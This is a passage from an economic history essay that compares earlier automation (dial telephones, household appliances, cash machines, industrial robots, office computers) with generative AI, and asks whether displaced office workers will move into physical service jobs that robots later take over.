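Almon Strowger invented the first mechanical switching system in 1889. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919, and the last local operators in its network stopped connecting calls in 1978, on Santa Catalina Island in California. The Depression and a wartime copper shortage slowed the conversion, but not enough to explain why it ended almost ninety years after Strowger's invention.

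AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor gave better service than operators. Even after the equipment improved, the company could not simply replace operators with it, because the rest of the telephone system depended on them. Feigenbaum and Gross describe how AT&T had to replace telephones and directories, rewire exchanges, change how it monitored and billed calls, and teach the public to dial. Regulators had to approve new prices. Preparing one exchange usually took two or three years.

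Telephone numbers were also a problem. In cities with several exchanges, callers used to ask for an exchange by name and then give four digits, but they couldn't dial a name on a dial with only numbers. AT&T printed letters beside the digits, so someone who had always asked for "Main 2368" could dial M-A-I and then 2368.

The size of the exchange also made a difference. With Q subscribers, the number of possible connections is:

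Q × (Q − 1) ÷ 2

A village with 100 telephone subscribers has 4,950 possible connections, while a town with 10,000 has almost 50 million. In Feigenbaum and Gross's simple model, the cost of manual switching rises in proportion to the number of possible connections. Automating a town with ten times as many subscribers would therefore save about a hundred times as much, which would more easily cover the fixed cost of the equipment.

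The model probably exaggerates the advantage of size, since operators connected only the calls that people made. The number of telephone employees per million calls fell from 15.5 in 1902 to 12.0 in 1917, before AT&T adopted the dial. Still, larger cities switched first. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least some dial service, compared with 79% of the next 50, 31% of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7% of the rest.

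Labour scarcity seems to have mattered less in telephone exchanges than on farms. AT&T's engineers complained of rising wages and too few suitable operators, but cities where more young women already had jobs did not automate sooner. Young women's employment is only a rough measure of scarcity, but this suggests that the company was reacting mainly to the growth of its own network, which needed more and more operators.

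AT&T might have been slow to cut costs because it was a regulated monopoly, though automation took about as long in Britain and Australia, where state postal services ran the telephones. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976. In Australia, the change lasted from 1912 to 1991.

Robots could face similar delays in service jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that a robot waiter must take orders, clear tables and bring the bill as well as carry food, all in time with the kitchen and the customers. Otherwise the restaurant has to reorganise the work around it. Office AI is easier to adopt because most firms already own the computers it runs on, though they may still have to change how they work. This is another reason to expect AI to displace office work before robots automate physical service jobs, and it doesn't depend on Moravec's paradox.

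### What the operators suggest about AI

The case fits the order claim so far. Machines took over a large part of an information job, more young women went to work in restaurants and beauty parlours, and people still do most table service and hairdressing more than eighty years later. The case does not support the causal claim, but it is only weak evidence against it, because the loss of 1.5% of young women's jobs was probably too small to change the market for restaurant machinery much.

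AI could affect many occupations in every city at once. An operator who lost a job in Lawrence in 1924 could look for the same work in Lowell, but a payroll clerk may find that employers everywhere have bought similar software. Local conditions mattered even for operators, since young women's employment did fall after the switch to dial in the cities that the Depression hit hardest.

Most importantly, office work was expanding. About 20% of American women working outside farming had white-collar jobs in 1900, and nearly 50% did by 1950. If the secretarial jobs of the 1920s and 1930s had not existed, and restaurants had also hired the women who became secretaries, the increase in restaurant work would have been about 64% larger, putting more downward pressure on restaurant wages. Clerical work has lost ground to computers since 1980, and AI may reduce demand for it further. Some American data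 already show falling employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

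## Domestic servants and household machines

Unlike telephone operators, domestic servants did physical service work, such as cooking, cleaning, washing clothes, carrying coal and looking after children. Their occupation almost disappeared as homes filled with machines, so it is the closest precedent for robots taking over cleaning and care. *Memories of a Working Woman* reports that the 1901 census recorded 1,691,000 female servants in England and Wales, about 40% of women with jobs. In 1911, more people still worked in indoor service than in farming, 1.30 million against 1.23 million, according to A Vision of Britain's *1911 Census of England and Wales*. By 1951, service accounted for 11% of women with jobs.

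### The decline of service

The table shows the share of American workers in domestic service, from Lebergott (1966), *Labor Force and Employment, 1800–1960*, and the number of servants relative to population, from Stigler (1946), *The Number of Servants, 1900-1940*. The 1951 count for Britain is from Stigler (1956), *Routine Personal Services*. British figures are for the year after the one shown.

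| Year | Servants as % of US labour force | US servants per 1,000 people | British servants per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 7.7 | – | – |
| 1880 | 6.5 | – | – |
| 1890 | 6.8 | – | – |
| 1900 | 6.2 | 19.8 | 41.3 |
| 1910 | 5.6 | 20.3 | 37.7 |
| 1920 | 4.0 | 14.0 | 32.5 |
| 1930 | 4.6 | 16.5 | 37.1 |
| 1940 | 4.1 | 15.9 | – |
| 1950 | 3.0 | – | 17.4 |
| 1960 | 3.4 | – | – |

The 1920 census probably missed many servants, so it exaggerates both the drop in American domestic service in the 1910s and the recovery afterwards. By 1990, less than half of one percent of American workers worked in private households.

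British families began to do without servants long before they could buy household machines. About a third of households employed servants between 1550 and 1750, but only 12% did in 1851 (Wakelam, 2025, *Home Duties in the 1921 Census*).

### Did the servants leave first?

American homes had little machinery in the late nineteenth century. In 1890, only 24% of houses had running water, and the average household carried 7 tons of coal and 9,000 gallons of water a year (Econlib, 2003). Electricity reached roughly a third of homes by 1920 and two thirds by 1930. *Factors Affecting the Income of Servants* (Stigler, 1946) reports that manufacturers sold about 3,000 washing machines in 1909 and 500,000 in 1919. Vacuum cleaners date from about 1911, and sales passed a million a year in the 1920s.

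Machines came too late to explain much of the early decline in domestic service. The number of servants per 1,000 American families fell from 93 in 1910 to 61 in 1920. Even allowing for the undercount, washing machines can't have caused much of that drop, since the half million sold in 1919 was one for every 48 families.

Employers were already complaining that they couldn't find servants. In 1908, officials in Maine estimated that perhaps 10,000 jobs for permanent servants were unfilled, about as many as the state had servants. They blamed snobbery, because they thought servants' median pay of $4 a week plus room and board was better than shop or factory pay. Stigler suspected that the vacant jobs paid badly. Sager, in *The Transformation of the Canadian Domestic Servant, 1871–1931*, compared women's earnings in Canada's 1901 census and rejected the idea that free room and board made service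 the better deal. In Sager's account, the supply of servants shrank first, and employers then tried to replace them with household technology.

Servants' wages should rise faster than other people's if servants leave for better jobs, because families have to pay more to keep the rest, and more slowly if machines replace them. Between 1899 and 1939, the money wages of full-time female servants rose by 130%, while national income per worker rose by about 140%. Fewer servants got free board by the end, so their total pay rose by less than 130%. This suggests that families wanted fewer servants while women were becoming less willing to serve.

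In the 1940s, by contrast, servants' full-time earnings rose by 165%, against 132% for all workers, while the number of servants per 1,000 families fell from 60 to 34, as one would expect if workers were leaving domestic service. Black women made up nearly half of female servants. The proportion of employed Black women who worked in service fell from 60% to 42% over the decade, which is evidence against Stigler's view that other industries probably had not yet drawn many of them away.

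The best evidence that servants could leave without machines to replace them comes from the Second World War. Between 1939 and 1944, the number of servants fell by an estimated one fifth in the United States and two thirds in the United Kingdom. Factories were making weapons, so few families could have bought a new washing machine. *Women's Occupations Through Seven Decades* (Hooks, 1947) reports that the shares of American women in factory and clerical jobs grew during the war as domestic service shrank.

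### Why families wanted fewer servants

Household appliances were only one reason for the fall in demand for servants. Factories took over much of the cooking. Commercial bakeries used 15% of the country's wheat flour in 1899 and 43% in 1939, and production of canned vegetables per person grew fivefold. Families also had fewer children.

Stigler thought a more equal distribution of income might be the largest part of the explanation. In 1935–36, the richest 2.6% of families accounted for 46% of spending on servants, and the incomes of the rich had fallen sharply relative to the average since 1929. Across American states in 1940, servants were more common where the top 1% received a larger share of income. Average income had no detectable effect, but it was so closely correlated with servants' wages that Stigler could not rule one out.

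If AI made a few people much richer and put many others out of work, more families could afford servants and more people would look for those jobs. Stigler also estimated that a 1% rise in servants' wages reduced the number employed by 2.3%. On that estimate, which Stigler called tentative, a 10% fall in wages would create about 23% more jobs. Displaced office workers could therefore become cleaners without taking jobs from existing cleaners, although all the cleaners would earn less.

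### Laundry, one step at a time

In 1900, 98% of American households washed clothes on a scrubboard that cost 12 cents. The work was so unpleasant that many families who could not afford a live-in maid paid a laundress. A laundress could go to a different house each day, so the 528,000 people doing this work in 1910 might have served 2.6 million families, or one in eight.

Laundresses first faced mechanised competition from commercial steam laundries, which collected linen from many homes, washed it in large powered machines and returned it. Employment in power laundries rose from 124,000 in 1909 to 265,000 in 1929. The number of laundresses fell by 170,000 over roughly the same period, so the new laundry jobs equalled about four fifths of the loss. Some of the washing had moved from homes to factories, where people were still paid to do it.

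Home washing machines then brought laundry back into the home. Sears, Roebuck sold a hand-operated washer for $2.50 in 1896 and an electric one for $46.95 in 1910. Between 1926 and 1939, wholesale prices of standard washing machines fell from about $80 to $30. In 1913, the winner of a competition to promote washing machines wrote a letter listing the savings from owning one, including $63 in wages to servants and washerwomen and $37.80 for time. The letter was advertising, but it shows how a household might have applied the break-even condition.

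A household can meet that condition more easily than a business. A hotel must pay someone to load its washing machine, but a housewife loaded hers for nothing, so a machine that did half of a laundress's work could save all of her wages. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2013) describes how, as a result, the middle-class woman no longer needed hired help but now did the laundry herself, usually several times a week.

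The shift was gradual, and commercial laundries employed 317,000 people in 1948, more than ever before. Washing machines could even create work for servants. Stigler thought the machines had probably moved laundry from businesses into homes, where some families paid a servant to do it.

Here is what happened to each step:

| Step | With a scrubboard | With modern home machines |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and sorting | By hand | By hand |
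| Getting hot water | Carry it in and heat it on the stove | Pipes and a water heater |
| Washing | Rub each piece on the board | The machine churns the whole load |
| Rinsing and wringing | By hand, or with a hand-cranked wringer | The same machine rinses and spins |
| Drying | Hang each piece up | A dryer, or still a line |
| Ironing | By hand, with irons heated on the stove | By hand, with an electric iron |
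| Folding and putting away | By hand | By hand |

Penn Today describes a test in which researchers timed a woman they called Mrs. Verett. Before she had electricity, she took about four hours to wash a 38-pound load and four and a half to iron it, even with a gas-powered washing machine. With an electric washer, dryer and iron, and a heated water supply, she washed a similar load in 41 minutes and ironed it in an hour and three quarters. She also walked about 670 feet instead of 6,300.

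All of this equipment does laundry differently from the way a laundress did it. A washing machine moves water and clothes around in a tub, so engineers could build one without solving the problem of how to grip a wet shirt. Pipes removed the need to carry water, and clothes made from wash-and-wear fabrics needed less ironing. The steps that remain manual mostly require someone to pick up limp cloth and decide what to do with it. Nobody has found a cheap way to redesign these steps, and developers of laundry-folding robots are still trying to automate them directly.

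Barbers lost work in a similar way. The safety razor made it easy for men to shave themselves, although no machine took over the job of shaving customers. Gillette sold 91,000 razors in 1904 and 451,000 in 1915, and the US government later gave one to each soldier. The number of barbers per 1,000 American men and boys fell from 4.2 in 1930 to 2.6 in 1950.

A payroll clerk who becomes a cleaner could therefore lose work to cheap tools that lead customers to do the cleaning themselves, as well as to robots that can do the whole job. Care aides are better protected from the first risk, because a frail client who needs help getting out of bed can't do the steps a machine leaves undone, though a relative might.

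### Did the machines save any time?

In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued that household machines saved housewives little time, since women with many appliances spent as long on housework as women had in the early twentieth century. The appliances mainly replaced work that men, children and servants used to do, and Cowan found that middle-class women struggled to meet rising standards of cleanliness.

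*Engines of Liberation* (Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu, 2005) argues that appliances helped free women from the home. In its economic model, households decide whether to buy the new machines and whether a married woman should take a job. The paper concludes that the model can help explain why so many more married women worked by the end of the twentieth century.

Measured hours support Cowan for the first part of the century. *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* (Ramey 2009) linked old time diaries to modern surveys. Women of prime working age spent only about six fewer hours a week on housework, including childcare and shopping, in 1965 than in 1900. By 2005, their weekly hours had fallen by another 12. Men's weekly hours rose by 13 between 1900 and 2005, and the average for the whole population rose slightly.

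The loss of servants explains only part of this. In 1900 there were 94 servants per 1,000 families. If each worked 60 hours a week, they supplied an average of less than six hours a week per family, and most families had no servant at all. Mrs. Verett's new machines saved her six hours on a load of laundry, but in most homes like hers, a departed maid's work is unlikely to have filled the time saved. Higher standards probably mattered more, because people wash clothes more often when washing is easy.

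Ramey's dates also fit poorly with the argument that appliances led women to take jobs. Two thirds of the fall in women's housework came after 1965, when washing machines and vacuum cleaners were no longer new. Ideas for India's *Fruits of liberation* sets out the rival explanation, that social norms and the nature of jobs changed. A woman with a good job may also buy a dishwasher because she has less time and more money. Greenwood and colleagues show that appliances could have had a large effect, but their model's fit with the rise in employment does not rule out these other explanations.

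### When other jobs became scarce

In Britain, shop and office jobs helped draw women out of live-in service, so losing such jobs could push workers back into it. Something similar happened between the wars, when the depression, welfare policies and pressure from the media pushed many women back into service, according to the University of Cambridge's account of research by the historian Lucy Delap. The number of servants per 1,000 people rose from 32.5 in 1921 to 37.1 in 1931.

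Plentiful maids would have given their employers less reason to buy machines, as the wage channel implies, but the effect on total sales need not have been large. A Vision of Britain's *1931 Census of England and Wales* shows that only 4.8% of families had a live-in servant. For most other families, a washing machine would have saved their own time rather than a maid's, so maids' wages hardly affected whether it was worth buying.

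Household machines did not end paid housework. Todd, in *Domestic Service and Class Relations in Britain, 1900-1950*, describes how part-time cleaners replaced live-in housemaids between the 1900s and the 1950s, and reports that one in ten British households employed domestic workers when Todd was writing. Delap links the continuing demand to dual-career couples with children. In the United States, some paid cleaning and care work also returned after 1980, when most of the homes involved already had a washing machine and a vacuum cleaner.

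## Computers, factory robots and the growth of service jobs since 1980

Paid cleaning and care work began to grow again in the United States just as computers were spreading through offices. Economists have measured this period better than any earlier case of machines displacing clerical work. For about 25 years, office jobs became scarcer and more people without a college education took low-paid jobs looking after others.

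US labour statistics call those jobs service occupations. The group includes cleaners, waiters, care aides, hairdressers and security guards, but not other service-sector workers such as bankers, lawyers and doctors.

In 2003, the economists Maarten Goos and Alan Manning gave the name job polarization to a pattern in which employment grows in the best-paid and worst-paid occupations and shrinks in between. *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (Autor, 2014) reports that sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs together fell from 60% of US employment in 1979 to 46% in 2012. Between 1993 and 2010, the share of jobs in middle-paid occupations also fell in all 16 European countries with comparable data, and the share in low-paid occupations rose in 14 of them.

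### How cheaper computers could create service jobs

In *The Growth of Low Skill Service Jobs* (2012, final version published in 2013), Autor and Dorn explain the growth of these jobs with a model of an economy that produces goods and services. Services, such as haircuts and cleaning, need only manual work. Goods need abstract work, such as managing and designing, and routine work, such as bookkeeping, so an office clerk counts as a goods worker. Computers can replace only the routine work.

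College-educated people do the abstract work. Everyone else chooses between routine and manual work, whichever pays them more. They are all equally good at manual work, but some are better than others at routine work. The model then runs as follows:

1. Computers get cheaper, so employers use more of them and will pay less for a person to do the same routine tasks.
2. As routine wages fall relative to manual wages, some clerks become cleaners. The clerks who were least good at routine work go first, because they give up the least pay.
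3. Computers make goods cheaper but not services, which become relatively expensive through the Baumol effect.
4. If households go on buying services anyway, cleaners' wages rise and more clerks follow.

The last step might not happen. Households could respond to expensive services by buying goods instead, as they did when they bought washing machines and stopped paying laundresses. The outcome depends on two elasticities of substitution, which measure how easily one thing can replace another when relative prices change. Workers move into services if:

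elasticity between computers and routine workers > elasticity between goods and services

Suppose computers become 10% cheaper relative to clerks, and firms respond by using 20% more computing per clerk, an elasticity of about 2. Suppose also that services become 10% more expensive relative to goods, and households respond by buying 5% fewer services per unit of goods, an elasticity of about 0.5. Firms then replace clerks with computers much more readily than households replace services with goods, so clerks move into service jobs such as cleaning. If the two elasticities were reversed, households would switch to goods, firms would still need people to help make them, and clerks would stay in their jobs.

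The exact threshold also depends on how much routine work goes into making goods, so the condition is slightly easier to meet than the inequality suggests. Cleaners' wages keep up with managers' wages in the long run only under a stricter condition, that the elasticity between goods and services is no higher than 1.

No machine in the model can do manual work, so the model can't show whether robots would also take over the cleaning jobs that displaced clerks move into. But it suggests that a cheap cleaning robot would raise the second elasticity, because households could buy a good in place of a service. The flow of workers into cleaning could then stop or reverse.

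### Comparing 722 local labour markets

Autor and Dorn found that service occupations rose from 9.9% of US work hours in 1980 to 12.9% in 2005. Among workers without a college education, the share rose from 12.9% to 19.8%. Real wages in these occupations grew by 6.4% a decade, or about 17% over the period. The service share of employment had been flat from 1959 to 1979, according to Autor.

Pay and hours in service work both rose, which suggests that households and businesses wanted more of it. If displaced clerks had simply crowded into cleaning, cleaners' pay should have fallen.

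Many other things changed after 1980, so national trends can't show that computers were responsible. Autor and Dorn therefore compared the 722 commuting zones that cover the mainland United States. A commuting zone is a group of counties where people both live and work. They scored each occupation by how much routine, manual and abstract work it involved, and classed the most routine third of employment as routine jobs. If the model is right, places that started with a larger share of routine jobs should have changed the most.

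Places with more routine work adopted more computers and moved more of their less-educated workers into service occupations. Wages there grew more at the top and bottom of the pay scale than in the middle, and larger numbers of highly educated workers moved in.

A place might have had many routine jobs in 1980 for temporary reasons, such as a local boom, which could also have affected its restaurants and care homes. To avoid this problem, Autor and Dorn predicted each place's routine share from its industries in 1950, long before any firm could have chosen a location with office computers in mind. For each industry, they multiplied its share of local jobs by the share of its workers in other states who did routine jobs, and added the results.

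Take an imaginary town where 30% of workers were in insurance in 1950 and 70% were in mining. If 60% of insurance jobs and 10% of mining jobs elsewhere were routine, the town's predicted share is:

0.30 × 60% + 0.70 × 10% = 25%

A town with more insurance and less mining would have a higher predicted share, and service jobs did grow faster in places like that.

This method rules out temporary local conditions as explanations, but not lasting ones. For example, a city with many insurers and banks in 1950 may have had more rich professionals in 1990, and rich professionals eat out more. Autor and Dorn tested several such explanations, including rising top incomes, ageing, women's employment and the movement of jobs abroad, and still found the link with routine work. Their study is therefore the strongest evidence that automating office work can increase the number of people doing physical service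 work, though it doesn't show that machines then replace those workers.

### Objections about timing and pay

*Don't Blame the Robots* (Mishel, Shierholz and Schmitt, 2013) argued that service occupations were too small a group to explain as much as economists claimed. Excluding public safety workers, they made up less than 13% of employment in 2007, up only 2.1 percentage points since 1979. Over the same period, the share of employment in all low-wage occupations fell from 21.1% to 20.0%. Middle-wage jobs had been shrinking since at least 1950, so their decline could hardly explain why wage inequality began to grow at the end of the 1970s.

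They also objected to the timing. Nearly all the growth in service wages came in the late 1990s, when by their figures the service share of employment was flat. Most of the growth in service employment came in the 2000s, when service wages were falling. Averages from 1980 to 2005 combine the two periods, so pay and employment appear to have risen together.

Autor replied that Mishel and colleagues' employment figures differed from other research, including the Bureau of Labor Statistics' own tabulations. The government changes its list of occupations about every ten years, and Autor thought Mishel and colleagues' adjustments for this had produced odd results. He also pointed to the steep movement of less-educated workers from routine jobs into service jobs. Mishel and colleagues accepted that this had happened but attributed it mainly to the shrinking number of less-educated workers. Autor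 found it unclear why a fall in the number of such workers would raise the share of them working in services.

The proportion of workers without a college education who have service jobs can rise even if nobody switches to a service job. Suppose that 10 in every 100 workers have service jobs, and that none of the 10 went to college. If the number of workers without a college education falls from 80 to 60, the proportion of them in service jobs rises from 12.5% to 16.7%. The rise from 12.9% to 19.8% therefore probably overstates how many people moved. But the shrinking number of workers without a college education can't explain why service jobs also grew as a share of all work, or why they grew faster in places with more routine jobs.

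Autor largely conceded the point about pay. Service employment grew faster after 2000, but service wages fell. Autor had a "strong hunch" that the supply of workers had changed. Research by Christopher Smith and others found that people who would once have had middle-paid jobs, including displaced workers and new entrants, were taking manual jobs instead. Because the economy was weak, they competed with less-educated workers and held wages down. Service jobs are especially open to this competition because they need little training. In the 1990s, by contrast, employers were short of workers and service pay rose.

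In the Economic Policy Institute's *Broadening Agreement That Job Polarization Wasn't Present in the United States*, Mishel took Autor's paper as a change of mind and welcomed it as an acknowledgement that polarization had stopped in the 2000s. Growth in the best-paid occupations had slowed. But the argument was mostly about wage inequality, and Mishel and colleagues said they had no strong view on whether computers had caused polarization. The bottom of the job market matters more for a displaced clerk, and both sides agree that service jobs grew in number and paid less in the 2000s.

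If Autor's hunch is right, the 2000s are the closest modern example of the wage channel at work, and it worked against robots.

### The stall after 2010

Deming, Ong and Summers (2025), in *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market*, tracked five groups of service occupations and found that growth in all five stalled in the early 2010s. Food service and personal care fell sharply in the pandemic and had only partly recovered by 2024. By then, service occupations outside health support, which includes home care aides, had lost nearly all their gains from the 2000s.

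Office work kept shrinking meanwhile. Office and administrative jobs fell by 12% in the decade to 2012 and by 22% in the next. The three periods look quite different from each other:

| Period | Office jobs, as a share of employment | Service jobs | Service wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | Falling | Growing, though Mishel and colleagues dispute the timing | Rising |
| 2000–2007 | Falling | Growing fastest | Falling |
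| 2010s | Falling faster | Stalled | Rising |

In the 2010s, job growth shifted to highly paid occupations. Their share of employment rose by slightly more than 4 percentage points between 2016 and 2022, while the shares of low-paid and middle-paid occupations each fell by about 2. This suggests that losing office jobs doesn't reliably push people into service work, since the 2010s would otherwise have been the best decade for service jobs. These shares don't track individual workers, so they don't show that former clerks became managers. Some clerks probably retired, and younger people trained for something else.

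Deming and colleagues blame the stall mainly on rising wages for low-paid work and a shortage of workers, rather than on robots. They add that higher labour costs could in theory encourage automation, such as self-service checkouts. Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that AI was only one possible explanation and that many of the lost jobs did not seem to be coming back. The ones that had returned were in food service, hairdressing and manicures, medical assistance and some kinds of cleaning, most of which must be done in person.

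Shops lost far more jobs, with 850,000 fewer retail sales workers in 2023 than in 2013, a fall of 25%, while the economy added more than 19 million jobs. Deming and colleagues think the likely cause is better technology in online retail, including AI that predicts what customers want and how much stock to hold. Customers ordered from home, so shop workers lost jobs without robots taking over their tasks in the shop. Some of the physical work moved to warehouses and delivery vans, much as laundry had once moved from kitchens to steam laundries. Employment of order fillers, shelf stockers and van drivers grew.

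These changes were slow by historical standards. Deming and colleagues added up the changes in each occupation's share of jobs, decade by decade, and found less change from 1990 to 2017 than in any earlier period back to 1880. A service sector that absorbed displaced clerks over 25 years might not be able to absorb them if the change took only five.

### Bank tellers, cash machines and phones

Bank tellers are an even clearer example of how a job can shrink without a robot doing the work. US statistics class tellers as office workers, but much of their work is physical and face to face, such as taking cheques, counting out notes and checking customers' identities.

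Chemical Bank installed the first American cash machine on Long Island in 1969, according to the Conversable Economist (2015). The country had about 100,000 by 1990 and 400,000 by 2015. A cash machine is a simple service robot, since it dispenses money that a person used to hand over. Yet the number of tellers stayed broadly stable from 1980 to 2010, according to Fortune (2026). Each branch needed fewer tellers, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them.

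A hypothetical bank has 10 branches with 20 tellers in each. If cash machines let each branch manage with 14, that alone would cut 60 jobs. But if the bank uses the savings to open four more branches, it employs 196 tellers, almost as many as before. This reinstatement of jobs depends on customers wanting more branches.

Then customers began to need fewer branches because they could, for example, deposit a cheque by photographing it with a phone. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* reports 339,200 tellers in 2025 and projects a further 13% fall by 2035, because of online banking, branch closures and more capable cash machines.

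Estimates differ on how far teller employment has fallen since 2010. The University of Michigan reports about 600,000 tellers in 2010, which would mean a drop of more than 40%. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* puts the decline at nearly 30%, which implies fewer than 500,000 tellers in 2010. It also finds that job advertisements fell by almost two thirds, so banks seem to be hiring far fewer tellers.

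Anyone forecasting bank teller jobs from what machines could physically do would have been wrong about both cash machines and phones. They would have expected large losses from cash machines, which hardly changed the number of tellers, and no losses from phones, which can't count banknotes but did reduce teller jobs.

Office AI could affect physical service work in the same indirect way. A firm that needs half as many clerks may rent half as much space, and the people who cleaned the other half would lose work even if nobody builds a good cleaning robot. Nearby cafés would lose customers too. This demand channel could affect some jobs sooner than robots do. Care work is less exposed to it because clients would still need someone to help them out of bed, although a video call could replace a visit to check that they have taken their medicine.

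### Industrial robots

Robots began taking over physical work in factories decades before generative AI. General Motors put the first industrial robot, the Unimate, to work in New Jersey in 1961, where it lifted hot metal castings out of a machine. Robots later spread to welding, painting and assembly, especially in car plants.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, measured how industrial robots affected American workers between 1990 and 2007. Like Autor and Dorn, they compared 722 commuting zones. They calculated each zone's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and how quickly each industry was adopting them, so a zone with many car workers counted as much more exposed than one with many hotel workers.

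American car makers might have bought robots for reasons that also affected jobs, such as a wave of strikes or a fall in sales. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used robot adoption in the same industries in Europe. If European car makers were installing robots too, the likely reason was that the robots had improved.

One more robot per 1,000 workers reduced the share of a zone's working-age population with a job by 0.39 percentage points, relative to other zones, and reduced wages by 0.77%. In a zone with 100,000 people of working age and 60,000 workers, 60 more robots would mean about 390 fewer people in work, or more than six per robot. That loss includes people who never worked near a robot, such as waiters whose customers lost their factory pay.

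Other places gained a little from cheaper cars and other goods. Allowing for this, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that one more robot per 1,000 workers cut the national employment rate by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. The country added about that many robots between 1993 and 2007, so the national loss was roughly 400,000 jobs. This estimate is less certain than the local one, which compares places directly, because it also depends on a model of trade between them.

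These findings are less hopeful than the history of the telephone operators, where employers hired the next generation of young women for other work. Manufacturing towns had not replaced the lost jobs, at least by 2007. This may be because a former operator in a big city could look for work in many kinds of offices and shops, while a town built around a car plant had fewer other jobs when the plant cut back. But Acemoglu and Restrepo's study period ended before the 2010s, and their method shows how places fared, not what each displaced worker did next.

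In *Robotization and occupational mobility*, Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2026) used more than 18 million résumés from 2000 to 2017 to see which jobs led to which others. They combined this with local wages to estimate what they call career value, the present value of what someone in a given job and place can expect to earn over a lifetime. A job with modest pay but good prospects can have a higher career value than a better-paid job with poor prospects.

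Like Acemoglu and Restrepo's work, the study used European robot adoption to isolate the effect of the technology. One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered local career values by about 1.5%, or $3,360. About two thirds of this came from lower wages and the rest from worse chances of moving up. In 2004, production workers often moved into management, engineering and other better-paid work. By 2016 they did so less often, and more of those who left production moved to jobs that paid the same or less. Robots were only one cause of that shift.

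People with 6 to 20 years' experience lost the most. Younger workers could change careers more easily, and older workers had skills and contacts that made them harder to replace. College education gave little protection. The estimates have weaknesses, since people who post résumés on job boards are not a random sample, and Petrova and colleagues had to infer local robot use from the industries in each area. Still, mid-career telephone operators also fared worse than beginners. A 40-year-old payroll clerk could therefore lose out even if care work were safe from robots.

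### Why factories came first

Before machine learning, whether machines could do a task depended more on whether it was routine than on whether it was mental or physical. Factory robots, for example, could do physical work that was routine. Autor counts "precisely executing a repetitive physical operation in an unchanging environment" as a routine task, alongside doing calculations and sorting records. Machines took over bookkeeping and spot welding because both follow rules, but they did not take over managing a team or making a bed.

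Carmakers also arranged the work to suit the robot. An engineer guides the robot's arm through a series of positions, which the controller stores and repeats. The robot doesn't have to recognise the car, and early robots could not see. If a part is five centimetres out of place, the robot may miss it, so a conveyor brings each car body to the same spot and clamps hold it still. A fence keeps people out of the way.

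A hotel can't do this with its guests. They leave towels in the bath or under the bed, and some guests are still asleep when it's time to clean. A cleaning robot has to find each towel, work out how to pick it up, and avoid throwing away anything that belongs to the guest.

Repetitive work also spreads a robot's cost over more hours. Suppose a welding robot costs $150,000 with installation and lasts ten years. It then costs $38,500 a year: $15,000 for the robot, $7,500 for interest at 5%, $6,000 for maintenance and $10,000 for supervision. If the plant runs two shifts, the robot might save 4,000 hours of work a year, so it would save money at any wage above about $9.60 an hour. The hotel-cleaning robot in the earlier example cost less than half as much to buy but saved only 1,500 hours a year, so it saved money only at wages above $16. Factory workers also tend to earn more than cleaners,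 which adds to the welding robot's financial advantage.

Sixty years of factory robots did not lead quickly to robots in hotels and care homes, because most of what engineers learned about fixed positions was of little use in a messy room. Cheaper computing led to both factory robots and office computers, and the office computers did not bring about the robots. Cheap processors ran payroll software and also controlled robot arms. Autor cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the cost of a standard set of calculations has fallen at least 1.7 trillion-fold since people did them by hand.

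Machine learning weakens the old limit on automation, because a system that learns from examples doesn't need a programmer to write down the rules. Autor calls this limit Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell". In 2014, Autor gave four examples of things people can do but can't explain: cracking an egg on the edge of a bowl, identifying a bird from a glimpse, writing a persuasive paragraph and developing a hypothesis. AI systems now do the last three, which produce information, but cracking an egg still requires a hand that can feel how hard to hit it.

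## Generative AI and office work, 2022–2026

By late 2026, AI agents could do much of what a clerk does at a computer. An agent is a language model that uses other software to carry out tasks in several steps. With access to an employer's files and email, it can collect timesheets, ask for missing ones, calculate overtime and answer routine questions from staff. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites a 2025 test by Patwardhan and colleagues in which AI matched or beat professionals nearly half the time. Models have improved a great deal since that test.

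Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that 25% of American workplaces use AI, but more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Genre and Parpais found in a Banque de France survey that two thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI in early 2026. The American figure includes very small workplaces, so the higher French figure doesn't necessarily mean France is ahead.

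Whether AI in offices leads to robots in physical service jobs depends partly on how many office jobs AI has removed and whether the people who would have held them are taking physical service work instead.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Together, the firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month.

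They found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, it grew by about 4%.

Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Since 2022, their employment has fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and risen by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in the others. This gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

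The 19% gap compares young people's employment in exposed jobs with their employment in other jobs, so it isn't the share of young people who lost work. Suppose 100 young people have exposed jobs and 100 have other jobs. If 10 of the next generation choose other jobs instead of exposed ones, the totals become 90 and 110, a gap of 18%, but 200 people still have jobs. Some of the real gap may reflect this kind of shift, which also happened after American cities got dial telephones. It can't all be a shift, because total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell by about 2% while employment of people aged 35 to 40 rose by 11%.

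The ADP sample is also poorly suited to finding young people who ended up waiting tables, because it includes too few restaurants, hotels and shops and leaves out part-time workers.

### Jobs that employers never filled

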